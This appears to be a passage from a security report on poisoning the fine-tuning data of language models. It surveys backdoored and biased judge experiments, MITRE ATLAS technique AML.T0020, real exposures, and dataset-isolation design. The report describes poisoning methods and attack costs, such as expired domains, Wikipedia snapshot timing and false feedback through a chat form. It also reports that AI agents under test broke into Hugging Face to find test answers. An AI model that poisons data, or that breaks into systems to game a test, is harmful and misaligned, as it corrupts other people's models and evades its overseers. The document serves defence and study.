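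The last two columns are the most relevant to preference data. An attacker who controlled text and labels, but not which examples to poison, gained nothing when the judge compared two responses. The large effects required an attacker who could edit the whole training set. The backdoor also affects only responses that contain the trigger, so the attacker needs a way to get such responses into the dataset the judge will label.

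Tong and colleagues removed the backdoor by averaging the parameters of the marking judge and the comparing judge. This reduced the share of top marks from 93.8% to zero, even though the researchers had poisoned both judges. The merged judge also agreed with GPT-4o mini, their reference, more often than the poisoned one had.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of what happens to a model trained on a corrupted judge's labels, which *BadJudge* doesn't test. They told a judge in its instructions that it loved a particular animal, then had it compare lists of numbers. A neutral "student" model wrote the lists, which never mentioned animals. For each prompt, they used the judge's probabilities to decide which of five lists to label as chosen and which as rejected.

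After DPO on these pairs, the student was more likely to name the judge's animal as its favourite. When the researchers swapped the labels, it was less likely to do so. The reversal shows that the labels carried the bias, so a developer who inspected only the responses would not have found its cause.

The researchers describe each label as one bit of information, but the judge also determined which two of the five lists were paired, so it had more influence than a single choice would give. The effect was weak for one of the three animals. The student and judge were also copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and earlier work had found stronger transfer between models of the same kind.

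An attacker may be able to inflate a judge's scores without poisoning the judge. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly changed the style of responses while keeping their meaning, and learned which changes each judge rewarded. In more than 65% of cases, their method raised the score an unmodified judge gave, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale. They warn that such manipulation could corrupt preference datasets, but they did not train a model on the resulting labels.

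## The MITRE ATLAS technique for training-data poisoning

MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It gives security teams a common vocabulary for describing attacks and planning defences. MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The July 2026 edition of *ATLAS* lists training-data poisoning as technique AML.T0020.

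### How the catalogue fits together

A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or staying there. ATLAS has 16 tactics, from gathering information about the target to causing damage. A technique is a way of achieving one of these goals, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques, numbered after a decimal point.

A mitigation is a defence that MITRE links to the techniques it may counter, usually with a sentence on how it helps. A case study breaks an attack into steps and matches each step to a technique and a tactic. Some describe real incidents, while others describe exercises, such as demonstrations by researchers.

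MITRE also grades each technique by maturity. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real incident. For example, MITRE rates tampering with the supply of AI hardware as feasible, publishing a poisoned dataset as demonstrated, and poisoning training data as realized. The grade doesn't indicate how often a technique occurs or how much harm it does.

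### What AML.T0020 covers

MITRE defines the technique as manipulating the data used to train or fine-tune a model in order to influence the model's behaviour. Accidental labelling errors are therefore not covered, even if they do the same damage. The entry applies to predictive models (including classifiers), generative models and agents.

An attacker may add, remove or modify samples. Karlsen and Eilertsen added 100 mislabelled security alerts to a dataset, and Rando and Tramèr modified existing prompts by inserting a trigger. Removing data can also work, though none of the experiments described so far relied on it.

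Suppose a dataset contains 100 nearly identical alerts, 70 labelled correctly and 30 labelled wrongly through honest mistakes. A simple classifier learns the majority label. To make it learn the wrong label instead, an attacker could flip 21 of the correct labels, leaving 49 right and 51 wrong, or delete 41 of the correctly labelled alerts, leaving 29 right and 30 wrong. Deletion takes about twice as many changes because a flip both removes a right label and adds a wrong one, but a reviewer who checked the alerts left after deletion would find only honest mistakes.

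The attacker may also alter "labels or annotations", which include the flipped classes and swapped preferences in the earlier experiments and the scores a judge gives to a response.

Finally, the attacker may manipulate the processes that collect data and feedback. Even without access to the stored dataset, a user might give false ratings to a chatbot's responses, or an intruder might repeatedly set off harmless alerts so that analysts label them benign.

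Poisoning can cause targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, worse performance and backdoors. MITRE sets no minimum for the number of poisoned examples or the success rate.

ATLAS lists the technique under only one tactic, persistence, which means keeping a foothold in a system after defenders change passwords or restart machines. Poisoning fits because its effects may remain in the model after the poisoned data is gone. For example, if an intruder alters a dataset during one afternoon of access, the company can close the account and restore the files, but a model already trained on the altered data may keep the unwanted behaviour unless later training on clean data removes it.

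MITRE lists two ways to introduce poisoned data: by gaining access to the training pipeline, or through the data supply chain. A chatbot user who submits false ratings doesn't clearly fit either category, because they haven't broken into the pipeline or tampered with a supplier's product. However, in its case study of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, MITRE classes users' messages as part of the data supply chain.

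### What the revision changed

The current text of MITRE's *Poison Training Data* entry dates from 31 July 2026. The earlier version is still on the website of D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences.

| | Earlier wording | July 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Datasets used by an AI model | Data used for training or fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | Modifying data or labels | Adding, removing or modifying samples; altering labels or annotations; manipulating feedback and collection |
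| Result | A hidden vulnerability that a trigger activates later | Targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, worse performance or a backdoor |
| Way in | The supply chain, or initial access to the system | The supply chain, or access to a training pipeline |

The biggest change is in which results of poisoning the definition covers. Read literally, the earlier definition covered only backdoors, so it would have excluded the attack that made spam filters block legitimate mail and the flipped preferences that made models write longer responses.

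Adding feedback and collection matters most for models that developers repeatedly fine-tune on logs and ratings. The mention of fine-tuning probably only makes explicit what "datasets used by an AI model" already included. MITRE also dropped a statement that poisoning may or may not involve changing labels, but the new list still allows for clean-label attacks.

The technique's description of how an attacker gains access has become more specific. An intruder who takes over a company's public web server has initial access to its systems but may be unable to reach the training pipeline, and dataset isolation is meant to prevent the intruder from reaching it.

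ATLAS has also dropped one of the tactics it listed for the technique. PromptRiskDB, a third-party database that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists the older version under both persistence and resource development. Resource development covers what attackers prepare in advance, such as accounts, tools and poisoned files.

MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* technique, formerly AML.T0019, covered attackers who publicly released a poisoned dataset, either new or adapted from an existing one. That number is missing from the July 2026 ATLAS data. The content appears to have moved to AML.T0115.000, part of a new technique for publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools. The new definition is close to the old one but also mentions fine-tuning and the manipulation of annotations and metadata.

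### Neighbouring entries

Four other entries overlap with AML.T0020.

| Entry | Tactic | Grade | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0115.000, Datasets | Resource development | Demonstrated | Publishes a poisoned dataset |
| AML.T0010.002, Data | Initial access | Realized | Gets in through data the victim obtains from others |
| AML.T0018.000, Poison AI Model | AI attack staging; persistence | Demonstrated | Changes a model's parameters to alter its behaviour |
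| AML.T0059, Erode Dataset Integrity | Impact | Demonstrated | Makes a dataset less useful or less trusted |

One attack can involve several of these techniques. An attacker might upload a poisoned collection of customer-service conversations to a public site (AML.T0115.000). A company downloads it (AML.T0010.002) and fine-tunes a model on it, which gives the model a backdoor (AML.T0020).

The data supply-chain entry covers how bad data arrives, regardless of its later effects. For example, a downloaded dataset might contain ordinary malware that infects the computer but never affects a model. MITRE also warns that companies often hire outside services to label private datasets, and that an attacker can alter those labels. Data that a company collected itself can therefore still be compromised through the supply chain.

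The entry on poisoned models overlaps with AML.T0020 because it includes training a model on poisoned data, but it also includes attacks that require no access to the victim's data. In an exercise called PoisonGPT, researchers edited the parameters of the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name that differed from the original's by one letter. The two models' accuracy on a test of toxic language differed by only 0.1%. A company that downloaded the altered model would have been exposed however well it had isolated its own datasets.

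An attack that erodes dataset integrity targets the dataset and the people who rely on it, so it can do harm even if nobody trains a model. Suppose an attacker changes 100 labels in a company's dataset of a million and proves it to the company, but doesn't reveal which ones. Without a clean copy, the company would have to recheck the whole dataset.

### The mapped mitigations

MITRE links seven mitigations to AML.T0020.

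| Mitigation | What the defender does |
|---|---|
| AML.M0001, Limit Model Artifact Release | Limits what it publishes about its production data, models and algorithms |
| AML.M0005, Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | Lets only approved users access training data, and restricts access to stored models |
| AML.M0007, Sanitize Training Data | Finds poisoned data and removes or repairs it before training, and repeats this for models that keep learning |
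| AML.M0008, Validate AI Model | Tests the model for backdoor triggers and monitors the model and its data for unexpected changes |
| AML.M0023, AI Bill of Materials | Lists every component used to build the system, which can include the history of its datasets |
| AML.M0025, Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Records each dataset's source and every modification |
| AML.M0035, AI Red Team | Plants harmless test poison in a representative pipeline to see whether the other defences catch it |

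PromptRiskDB lists six mitigations for the older entry. The seventh is probably the red-team mitigation, which MITRE added to the catalogue on 21 July 2026.

Access control is the only one of the seven mitigations that directly stops someone from changing a stored dataset. Publishing less makes an attack harder to tailor. Provenance records and a bill of materials can help a company trace a change and identify the models it affected.

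Sanitising and validation depend on finding the poison or its effects, which proved difficult in the earlier experiments. MITRE doesn't rank the mitigations or estimate how well they work.

The list isn't exhaustive either. MITRE recommends verifying the checksums of AI files and links that advice to compromised data supplies but not to AML.T0020, even though a checksum would also reveal a change to a dataset in the company's own storage.

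### Access control and network isolation

Access control determines which accounts may open or change a dataset, while network isolation determines which machines can connect to it. The table compares what each would do on its own, assuming the company has set it up correctly.

| Attacker | Access control | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder on a production server, with no approved account | Blocks | Blocks |
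| Intruder on a production server, with a stolen approved account | Doesn't block | Blocks |
| Employee in the training environment, without permission to edit the dataset | Blocks | Doesn't block |
| Approved labeller who flips labels | Doesn't block | Doesn't block |
| Customer whose false feedback enters the dataset | Doesn't block | Doesn't block |

Isolation helps most when an attacker has stolen an account. It also provides a second barrier if someone sets the permissions wrongly. But neither isolation nor permissions help when the attacker supplies data through a route the company has approved.

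MITRE's description of access control doesn't distinguish between reading training data and changing it. A company could follow the advice by approving a short list of users and still let all of them edit the dataset, when most may only need to read it. For malware hidden in AI files, MITRE specifically recommends restricting write access.

None of the seven mitigations mentions network separation. The closest of the 37 in the catalogue is AML.M0032, which recommends boundaries around the tools and data sources that AI agents use, including limits on network access. MITRE links it to attacks involving agents and to network scanning, but not to training-data poisoning.

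ATLAS doesn't recommend isolation, so the case for it has to rest on other grounds, but the omission isn't evidence that isolation fails. AML.M0005 doesn't specify how to restrict access to training data, so a separate network could be one way to do it.

### Tay, VirusTotal and the "realized" grade

The grade applies to all of AML.T0020, so a real incident of any kind the entry covers is enough to justify it. The two most directly relevant incidents in the catalogue, Tay and VirusTotal, didn't involve a backdoor trigger or a break-in to a stored dataset, and neither resembles the covert fine-tuning attacks in the experiments. The grade is therefore not evidence that criminals are already planting backdoors in fine-tuned language models.

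In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated a campaign to send it racist and abusive messages. They also used its "repeat after me" function, which made Tay repeat whatever a user wrote. Tay soon began using similar language with other people. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours of its launch and apologised.

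In MITRE's four-step case study, the attackers reached Tay through Twitter, entered its data supply through their messages, poisoned its training data and so damaged the model's behaviour. They deliberately manipulated a feedback process and caused unsafe behaviour, which fits the current definition well. The earlier wording is a poor fit because Tay needed no trigger to become offensive.

MITRE doesn't estimate how much of Tay's abusive language was learned and how much was repeated on command. Repeating a user's words doesn't change the program, so it isn't evidence of poisoning. The evidence for poisoning is that Tay used abusive language unprompted with innocent users. Microsoft shut Tay down quickly, so there is little evidence of how long the effect would have lasted.

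The other incident, which MITRE dates to 2020, involved VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on files that anyone can submit. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many versions of the same program in a short time. The versions had 74% to 98% similar code and the same compile time, which records when source code was turned into a runnable program.

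An unknown person used a tool that rewrites a program's code to turn one ransomware sample into many variants. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus companies began to classify them in the same family as the original. According to MITRE, the variants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to recognise that family.

The method fits the definition because the person added misleading samples to a shared source of training data. The incident resembles clean-label poisoning in that they controlled the files but not the labels, which came from the antivirus companies. However, it is debatable whether "ransomware" is a correct label for a copy that can't run.

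AML.T0020 requires an attempt to influence a model, but nobody knows who submitted the files or why. Antivirus programs might also have flagged the files only because they closely resembled real ransomware, without any model having learned from them. MITRE reports no test of whether a model trained on the variants made more mistakes on other files. The evidence for damage to the shared dataset is stronger, so the incident may be a better example of eroded dataset integrity than of a poisoned model.

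## Cases where outsiders could write to training data

Tay and VirusTotal accepted material from the public by design. Other companies have accidentally given outsiders access to their training data through a badly configured link or an access code left on a public page. Intruders have also broken into suppliers and hosting services. In each case, the questions are whether the outsiders had write access and whether anyone used it.

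### Storage links and access tokens

In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link on the code-sharing site GitHub for downloading image-recognition models. The link should have opened only those files, but according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, it opened the whole storage account. The account also held 38 terabytes of private material, including passwords, backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages.

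For nearly three years, anyone with the link could also overwrite or delete files. The link went public on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire in October 2021, but Microsoft's researchers extended the expiry date to 2051. Microsoft disabled the link on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz, a cloud-security company, reported the problem.

Wiz mainly warned that an attacker could have hidden malicious code in the models and infected the computers of people who downloaded them. The same access would also have allowed data poisoning, because an attacker could have changed any training data in the account. Wiz doesn't report any altered files. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Record that the link had exposed no customer data, but that doesn't show whether anyone overwrote a file. The storage service records the use of such links only if the owner turns on logging for the account, so an owner without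 logs might never learn of a change.

The second case involved access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. Developers sometimes leave them in code that they publish. In 2023, the startup Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub and found 1,681 such tokens. Security Boulevard's *Exposed Hugging Face APIs Opened AI Models to Cyberattacks* (2023) reports that the tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Meta. The tokens of 655 users allowed writing, and 77 of those gave write access to an organisation's account. Lasso's researchers could have changed the files of Meta's Llama and EleutherAI's Pythia models.

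The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets, according to The Decoder. This access makes the case more relevant to data poisoning than Microsoft's link, because a change to a shared dataset reaches every developer who downloads it afterwards. Lasso warned that an attacker could have poisoned training data, but its researchers had not found that anyone had done so.

During the investigation, Hugging Face retired one type of token. According to SecurityWeek, this in effect ended write access to the affected repositories but left read access open. Lasso also warned the tokens' owners, many of whom cancelled them immediately. The search showed which tokens worked at the time, but not how long they had been public or whether anyone else had used them.

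### Labelling suppliers

Companies that write and label fine-tuning data for others keep their clients' material on their own systems. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that the labelling company Scale AI had kept client material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document Practices* (Ticong, 2025) summarises the findings. The journalists reviewed 85 documents running to thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for work on Google's chatbot, labelled audio clips for Meta and 700 prompts for a project at xAI.

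Anyone with the link could edit some of the files. Ticong doesn't identify all of the editable ones, say how long they had been open, or report that any outsider changed one. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

An editable instruction manual could be as useful to an attacker as an editable dataset. If an outsider changed the rule for judging a certain kind of response, honest labellers would apply the new rule and produce the wrong labels. The dataset's records would show only labels from approved workers. Contractors also told the journalists that outsiders could edit some of the spreadsheets about workers, which included ratings such as "high quality" and "cheating". An attacker might have kept a malicious labeller on a project by changing their rating.

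The startup Mercor recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. In March 2026, a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library for connecting programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials from the companies that installed it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected.

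Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to AI systems. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach might also have compromised clients' datasets. The intruders may also have obtained details of how clients train their models, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions over the exposure of their personal information, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

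All of this describes hackers copying data. The altered version of LiteLLM that some news reports call "poisoned" is software, not training data. It is unclear from Nolan's account whether the credentials used against Mercor also allowed writing. Lapsus$ is an extortion gang and has to announce a theft to get paid for it, whereas someone who had changed a few hundred labels would have good reason to keep it secret.

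### Images on expired domains

An attacker can poison a company's training data without access to its systems if the company collects that data from places the attacker can write to. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this.

The first case involves large image datasets. Their publishers often distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, so each developer downloads the images from the original websites. Some of those sites' domain names have expired since the publisher made the list, and anyone can buy an expired name. The new owner can change the image that developers download, but not its caption in the list.

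Like a label flip, this attack gives the developer wrongly labelled examples, but the attacker changes the input and leaves the label alone. For instance, the attacker might supply a picture of something other than a dog for an example captioned "dog".

Carlini and colleagues calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by buying the domains with the most images per dollar. The table gives five of their results. The figures for purchases and downloads are minimums.

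| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it came out, because its publisher had spent nearly a year collecting it. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would have cost $60 a year.

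To find out whether developers still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They poisoned nothing, and their server answered every image request with an error message.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes a test attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a newly trained model misidentify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. Attacks intended to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, the attacker needs images with suitable captions, and the researchers picked theirs from domains that cost $1,000 in total. A budget of $60 buys domains with far more than 1,000 images, but those images may not have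 suitable captions.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, they found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed, usually for innocent reasons such as resizing. They checked a few thousand of the 4 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They could have missed a small attack on domains outside that sample.

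After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the datasets added hashes that let a developer detect a changed image. COYO-700M did not add them, and three large datasets released after the first version of the paper also lacked them.

### Wikipedia edits before a snapshot

The second attack applies to Wikipedia, which asks developers to download periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead of collecting pages from the live site. Volunteers usually reverse malicious edits within minutes. If a snapshot captures a page before volunteers reverse a malicious edit, the bad text stays in that snapshot permanently.

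Wikipedia copied its English articles twice a month. Each copy took nearly a day and followed a predictable order, so the researchers could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. They compared those predictions with 18 months of past edits and reversals, and made no edits of their own.

A malicious edit enters a snapshot only if the attacker makes it before Wikipedia copies the article and no one removes it before then. The researchers estimated that an average of 6.5% of well-timed edits would meet both conditions. Estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than the English edition.

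To be cautious about timing, the researchers counted an edit as successful only if the attacker made it before the earliest plausible copying time and nobody reverted it before the latest. But they left out the limits and bans that Wikipedia imposes on suspicious accounts, which they expected would keep the poisoned share of the encyclopedia well below 6.5%. If 6.5% of edits succeeded, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take edits to about 3,800 articles, and moderators would probably notice a campaign of that size. An attacker targeting only a few articles could try again at each snapshot.

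The joint government guidance on AI data security, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, repeats these figures, giving $1,000 as a typical cost of poisoning an image dataset and $60 as the lowest. It also says the analysis demonstrated that an attacker could successfully poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. That claim is stronger than the original finding, which was an estimate based on past edits and did not account for Wikipedia's defences.

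Both attacks mainly threaten pretraining, where developers use the most web data. They can also affect fine-tuning through smaller datasets built from the same sources. WikiQA, a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia, had more than 30,000 downloads, and the image collection LAION-Aesthetics takes almost all its pictures from a larger LAION list. A developer who downloads a small, specialised dataset may not realise that its contents came from pages anyone could edit.

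### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass a cybersecurity test. The campaign ran from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), and the agents spent about two and a half days of it inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still assessing the effects on customers. It published a fuller report on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names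 and files suggested a connection with the test.

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents obtained write permissions, and argues that accounts of the incident should distinguish write access from actual modification. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released, and no sign that the agents had written to a database from the machines it examined.

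There is therefore no known case of the agents altering a hosted dataset, but the statement about tampering covers only public datasets, and the one about databases covers only the machines that investigators examined. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which did not cover the extent of the compromise and so can't confirm or contradict either statement. There is little reason to suspect poisoning, since the agents were trying to find the answers and changing the datasets would not have helped.

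### Known access and known poisoning

The table sorts the cases by the route through which outsiders could reach the data.

| Route | Case | Could outsiders write? | For how long | Known changes to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Microsoft's link | Yes, to the whole account | Nearly three years | None reported |
| Credentials | Hugging Face tokens | Yes, including to 14 datasets | Unknown | None reported |
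| Supplier | Scale AI's documents | Yes, to some | Unknown | None reported |
| Supplier | Mercor | Not established | Unknown | None reported |
| Public source | Expired domains | Yes, to images but not captions | As long as the buyer keeps the domain | None found in two datasets |
| Public source | Wikipedia snapshots | Yes | Until an editor reverses the change | None by the researchers |
| Platform | Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, though not shown for every dataset | About two and a half days | None found |

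Several of these cases show that an attacker could have poisoned a fine-tuning dataset, though no real attacker is known to have done so in any of the cases. Someone with one of the leaked tokens could have added the few dozen or few hundred examples that were enough for an attack to work in many of the fine-tuning experiments.

The lack of known changes is stronger evidence that the data was left intact in some cases than in others. Hugging Face searched its logs after the break-in, and Carlini and colleagues compared images with earlier versions, so both had some chance of finding an alteration. For the leaked tokens and the editable documents, there may be no reported changes only because nobody has published the results of a check.

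Nobody has a reliable figure for how often poisoning happens. The security vendor Vectra AI says on its page *Data poisoning* that none of the surveys or analyst reports it consulted gives one. Carlini (2023) said in a talk that there were "almost no 'real' attacks" despite some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning. The incidents since then include no clear counterexample for fine-tuning data.

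Some publications make real attacks look more common than they are by counting demonstrations. A 2026 memorandum from INSS, an Israeli security research institute, lists Carlini and colleagues' work on Wikipedia and LAION among prominent "real-world" poisoning cases, alongside Tay, although the researchers poisoned neither source. Vectra AI says the threat is no longer theoretical, and cites malware in a popular model repository, which is an attack on software, and a study of poisoned medical text, which is an experiment.

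The small number of known cases might mean that attackers rarely bother, since stealing data or credentials pays more quickly. It might also mean that victims don't notice, because a backdoored model can pass its tests and its owner may no longer have a clean copy of the data for comparison.

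## Keeping training datasets off production networks

Microsoft's storage link and the leaked Hugging Face tokens worked from any computer on the internet. If Microsoft had kept its private files in separate storage that blocked outside connections, the link would have opened only the models Microsoft wanted to share. Dataset isolation similarly keeps training data out of reach of production systems.

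### Five areas for training data

OWASP, a software security non-profit, describes a control called "Segregate data" in *Development-time threats*, part of its online guide to attacks on AI systems, the AI Exchange. Under this control, developers store sensitive development data (training and test data, model parameters and technical documentation) in separate areas, give each area the protection it needs, and admit only people who work with that data directly.

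OWASP gives five examples of areas that can hold training data:

- an external area, for data the company obtains from others
- an application development area, for engineers who may need to see the training data but not change it
- a data engineering area, for the people who collect and process the data
- a training area, for the people who train the model on the processed data
- an operational area, for data the live system collects

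Isolating training data from production separates the operational area from the rest. OWASP also divides the development side, with the training area as the most protected part.

One reason to keep training data in a separate area is that a check is useful only if nobody can change the data afterwards. A filter can't find a poisoned example that an attacker inserts after it runs. OWASP describes the same limit for distortion, which adds noise to training examples so that the model doesn't learn the trigger. Distortion doesn't help if an attacker can change the data after the noise is added. Checks that run inside an area the attacker can't reach can also catch poison that entered earlier, at a supplier or during preparation. Isolation also protects the checking software, which an attacker could otherwise alter to let poison through.

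### Why the usual separation rule fits only partly

Control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, recommends separating development, test and production environments. OWASP considers it only a partial match for AI, because the sensitive data is usually in a different place.

A bank that builds a payment app keeps real customer accounts in production and tests the app with invented ones, so it guards production most closely and can have looser rules in development. But a bank that fine-tunes a fraud detector has to train it on real transactions, which puts sensitive records in the development environment. OWASP's *General controls* also contrasts this with conventional engineering, where companies normally avoid giving engineers such data.

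The difference matters for poisoning as well as privacy. Altering a training example can change the finished product, whereas altering an invented test account only spoils a test. A company could also follow the usual rule of keeping programmers out of production and still leave its training data open to every programmer on the development network. OWASP therefore recommends further divisions within development, since some developers never process data and don't need access to it.

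### Building the boundary

OWASP names the areas but leaves developers to design the boundaries. A fairly complete design has seven parts, most of which are ordinary network security.

1. Put the training data on its own network, with its own accounts. A password stolen from a production administrator then won't open the dataset. In a discussion draft on predictive AI, NIST (2026) suggests giving training pipelines and live services separate identities, and limiting each service account to specific datasets.
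2. Refuse every connection that starts in production. An intruder on a production server then can't search the dataset storage for software flaws, or log in to it with a stolen training account.
3. Bring new records in through a one-way import that writes to a quarantine area. The import can add files but can't change or delete accepted examples, so an intruder who tampers with incoming records can't rewrite old ones.
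4. Review each batch, and have a second person release it into the dataset. This catches crude poison and stops a single employee from adding examples unnoticed.
5. Give the training job a read-only snapshot, which is a frozen copy of the released data. An attacker then can't swap examples between the review and the training run.
6. Restrict outbound traffic to a short list of addresses. Malicious software on a training machine then can't send the data to its author or fetch further instructions. Nor can the job download images from the web as it runs, which would let the new owner of an expired domain supply them after the review.
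7. Log every login, import, release and change, in a place where the people and programs being monitored can't edit the log. Logging doesn't block a change, but it stops an intruder from hiding one by deleting the evidence. OWASP recommends watching for suspicious activity, such as changes outside office hours.

Importing files is the hardest part to get right, because the training network has to accept material from a network the company doesn't trust. If a production server sends the files, the training network needs an open inbound route, and an intruder can attack the program that receives them. The import is safer if a machine on the training network fetches the files from an export folder, because the connection then starts inside that network.

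That machine must still open files an attacker may have written, and a flaw in the software that reads them could let the attacker take over the machine. The company can reduce the risk by accepting only plain text in a fixed format and by giving the machine no access beyond the quarantine area. Some high-security organisations use a data diode, a hardware device that lets data through in only one direction.

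The read-only snapshot has a limit too, because it doesn't protect the examples once the training job has loaded them into memory. OWASP warns that outside software runs in the training environment, including data-processing libraries and the training framework, and that a malicious component could poison the data. Such a component couldn't change the stored examples, but it could change the loaded copies, and an investigator who later examined the snapshot would find nothing wrong.

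### An illustration: a support model and a hacked web server

A hypothetical retailer fine-tunes its customer-support model every week, using a dataset of 20,000 past chats. Each record holds the customer's messages, the model's responses and the customer's rating, and the retailer trains on the responses that customers rated as helpful. The website handles 500 new chats a day, or 3,500 a week. An attacker takes over the web server just after one weekly training run and keeps control until the next.

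Suppose first that the web server and the training job share storage. The server saves each chat in the folder the training job reads, so its account has write access, which the attacker can use to change any of the 23,500 records. The attacker can rewrite the model's past responses, delete examples in which it correctly refused a refund, or change the ratings. They can also alter the examples the retailer holds back for testing, so that the poisoned model passes. If the backups are in the same folder with the same permissions, the attacker can overwrite them too.

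With isolation, the web server has no account in the training environment and no route to it. The attacker can still change the week's 3,500 chats or add fake ones before the import collects them, but cannot reach the 20,000 accepted chats, the test examples or the checking software.

Isolation has cut the number of exposed records by 85%, but the risk of a successful attack may not have fallen as much. 3,500 records are still exposed, and in many of the fine-tuning experiments a few dozen or a few hundred poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed.

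Isolation helps the retailer more after it discovers the break-in, because it can discard one week's chats and retrain on the rest. If it had used shared storage, it would have to recheck all 23,500 records or find a clean copy that the attacker couldn't reach.

This advantage shrinks if the intruder goes unnoticed. After six weeks, 21,000 chats would have passed through the hacked server, slightly more than the whole original dataset. The retailer could use the log to identify the batches that arrived during those weeks, but only if it can work out when the break-in began.

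### Two hundred false chats

Now suppose the attacker has no server access and uses only the public chat form. Over one week, the attacker opens 200 chats under different names. In each one, the attacker uses the same unusual phrase, gets the support model to promise a refund that breaks the retailer's rules, and rates the response as helpful.

The web server saves these chats like any others. The import collects them, and they pass the format check because they are correctly formatted. Isolation doesn't stop them, because the attacker hasn't stolen an account or crossed a network boundary. Unless a reviewer notices something odd about the content, all 200 chats enter the next training run.

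An attacker using the form has less control than the one on the web server, who could write both sides of each conversation. They choose the customer's messages and the rating but have to get the support model to produce the bad response. In most of the experiments where a few dozen or a few hundred examples were enough, the attacker wrote the target response or chose its label, so two hundred false chats might fail here. They are most likely to work on a behaviour the model already shows occasionally, because the attacker needs examples of it to reward.

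The retailer could limit how many chats one person can contribute to training. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, gives a similar example, in which limiting how often outside customers' software can access a model makes it harder to poison the model quickly. An attacker with many accounts or plenty of time can get around such limits.

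### Isolation against OWASP's list of poisoning routes

OWASP lists five places where an attacker can poison training data, and adds that an insider could carry out several of these attacks. The table shows how isolation from production affects attacks at each place, assuming the company has set up the isolation correctly.

| Route | Effect of isolation | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
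| Changing data in storage | Closes the route from production | Change the data from inside the training environment |
| Changing data in transit | Narrows the route to the import | Alter new records before or during the transfer |
| Changing data at a supplier | None | Deliver poisoned examples through the normal channel |
| Poisoning the data behind a supplier's model | None | Supply a base model that already has a backdoor |
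| Entering false data into the live system | None | Submit chats, reviews or ratings as a customer |
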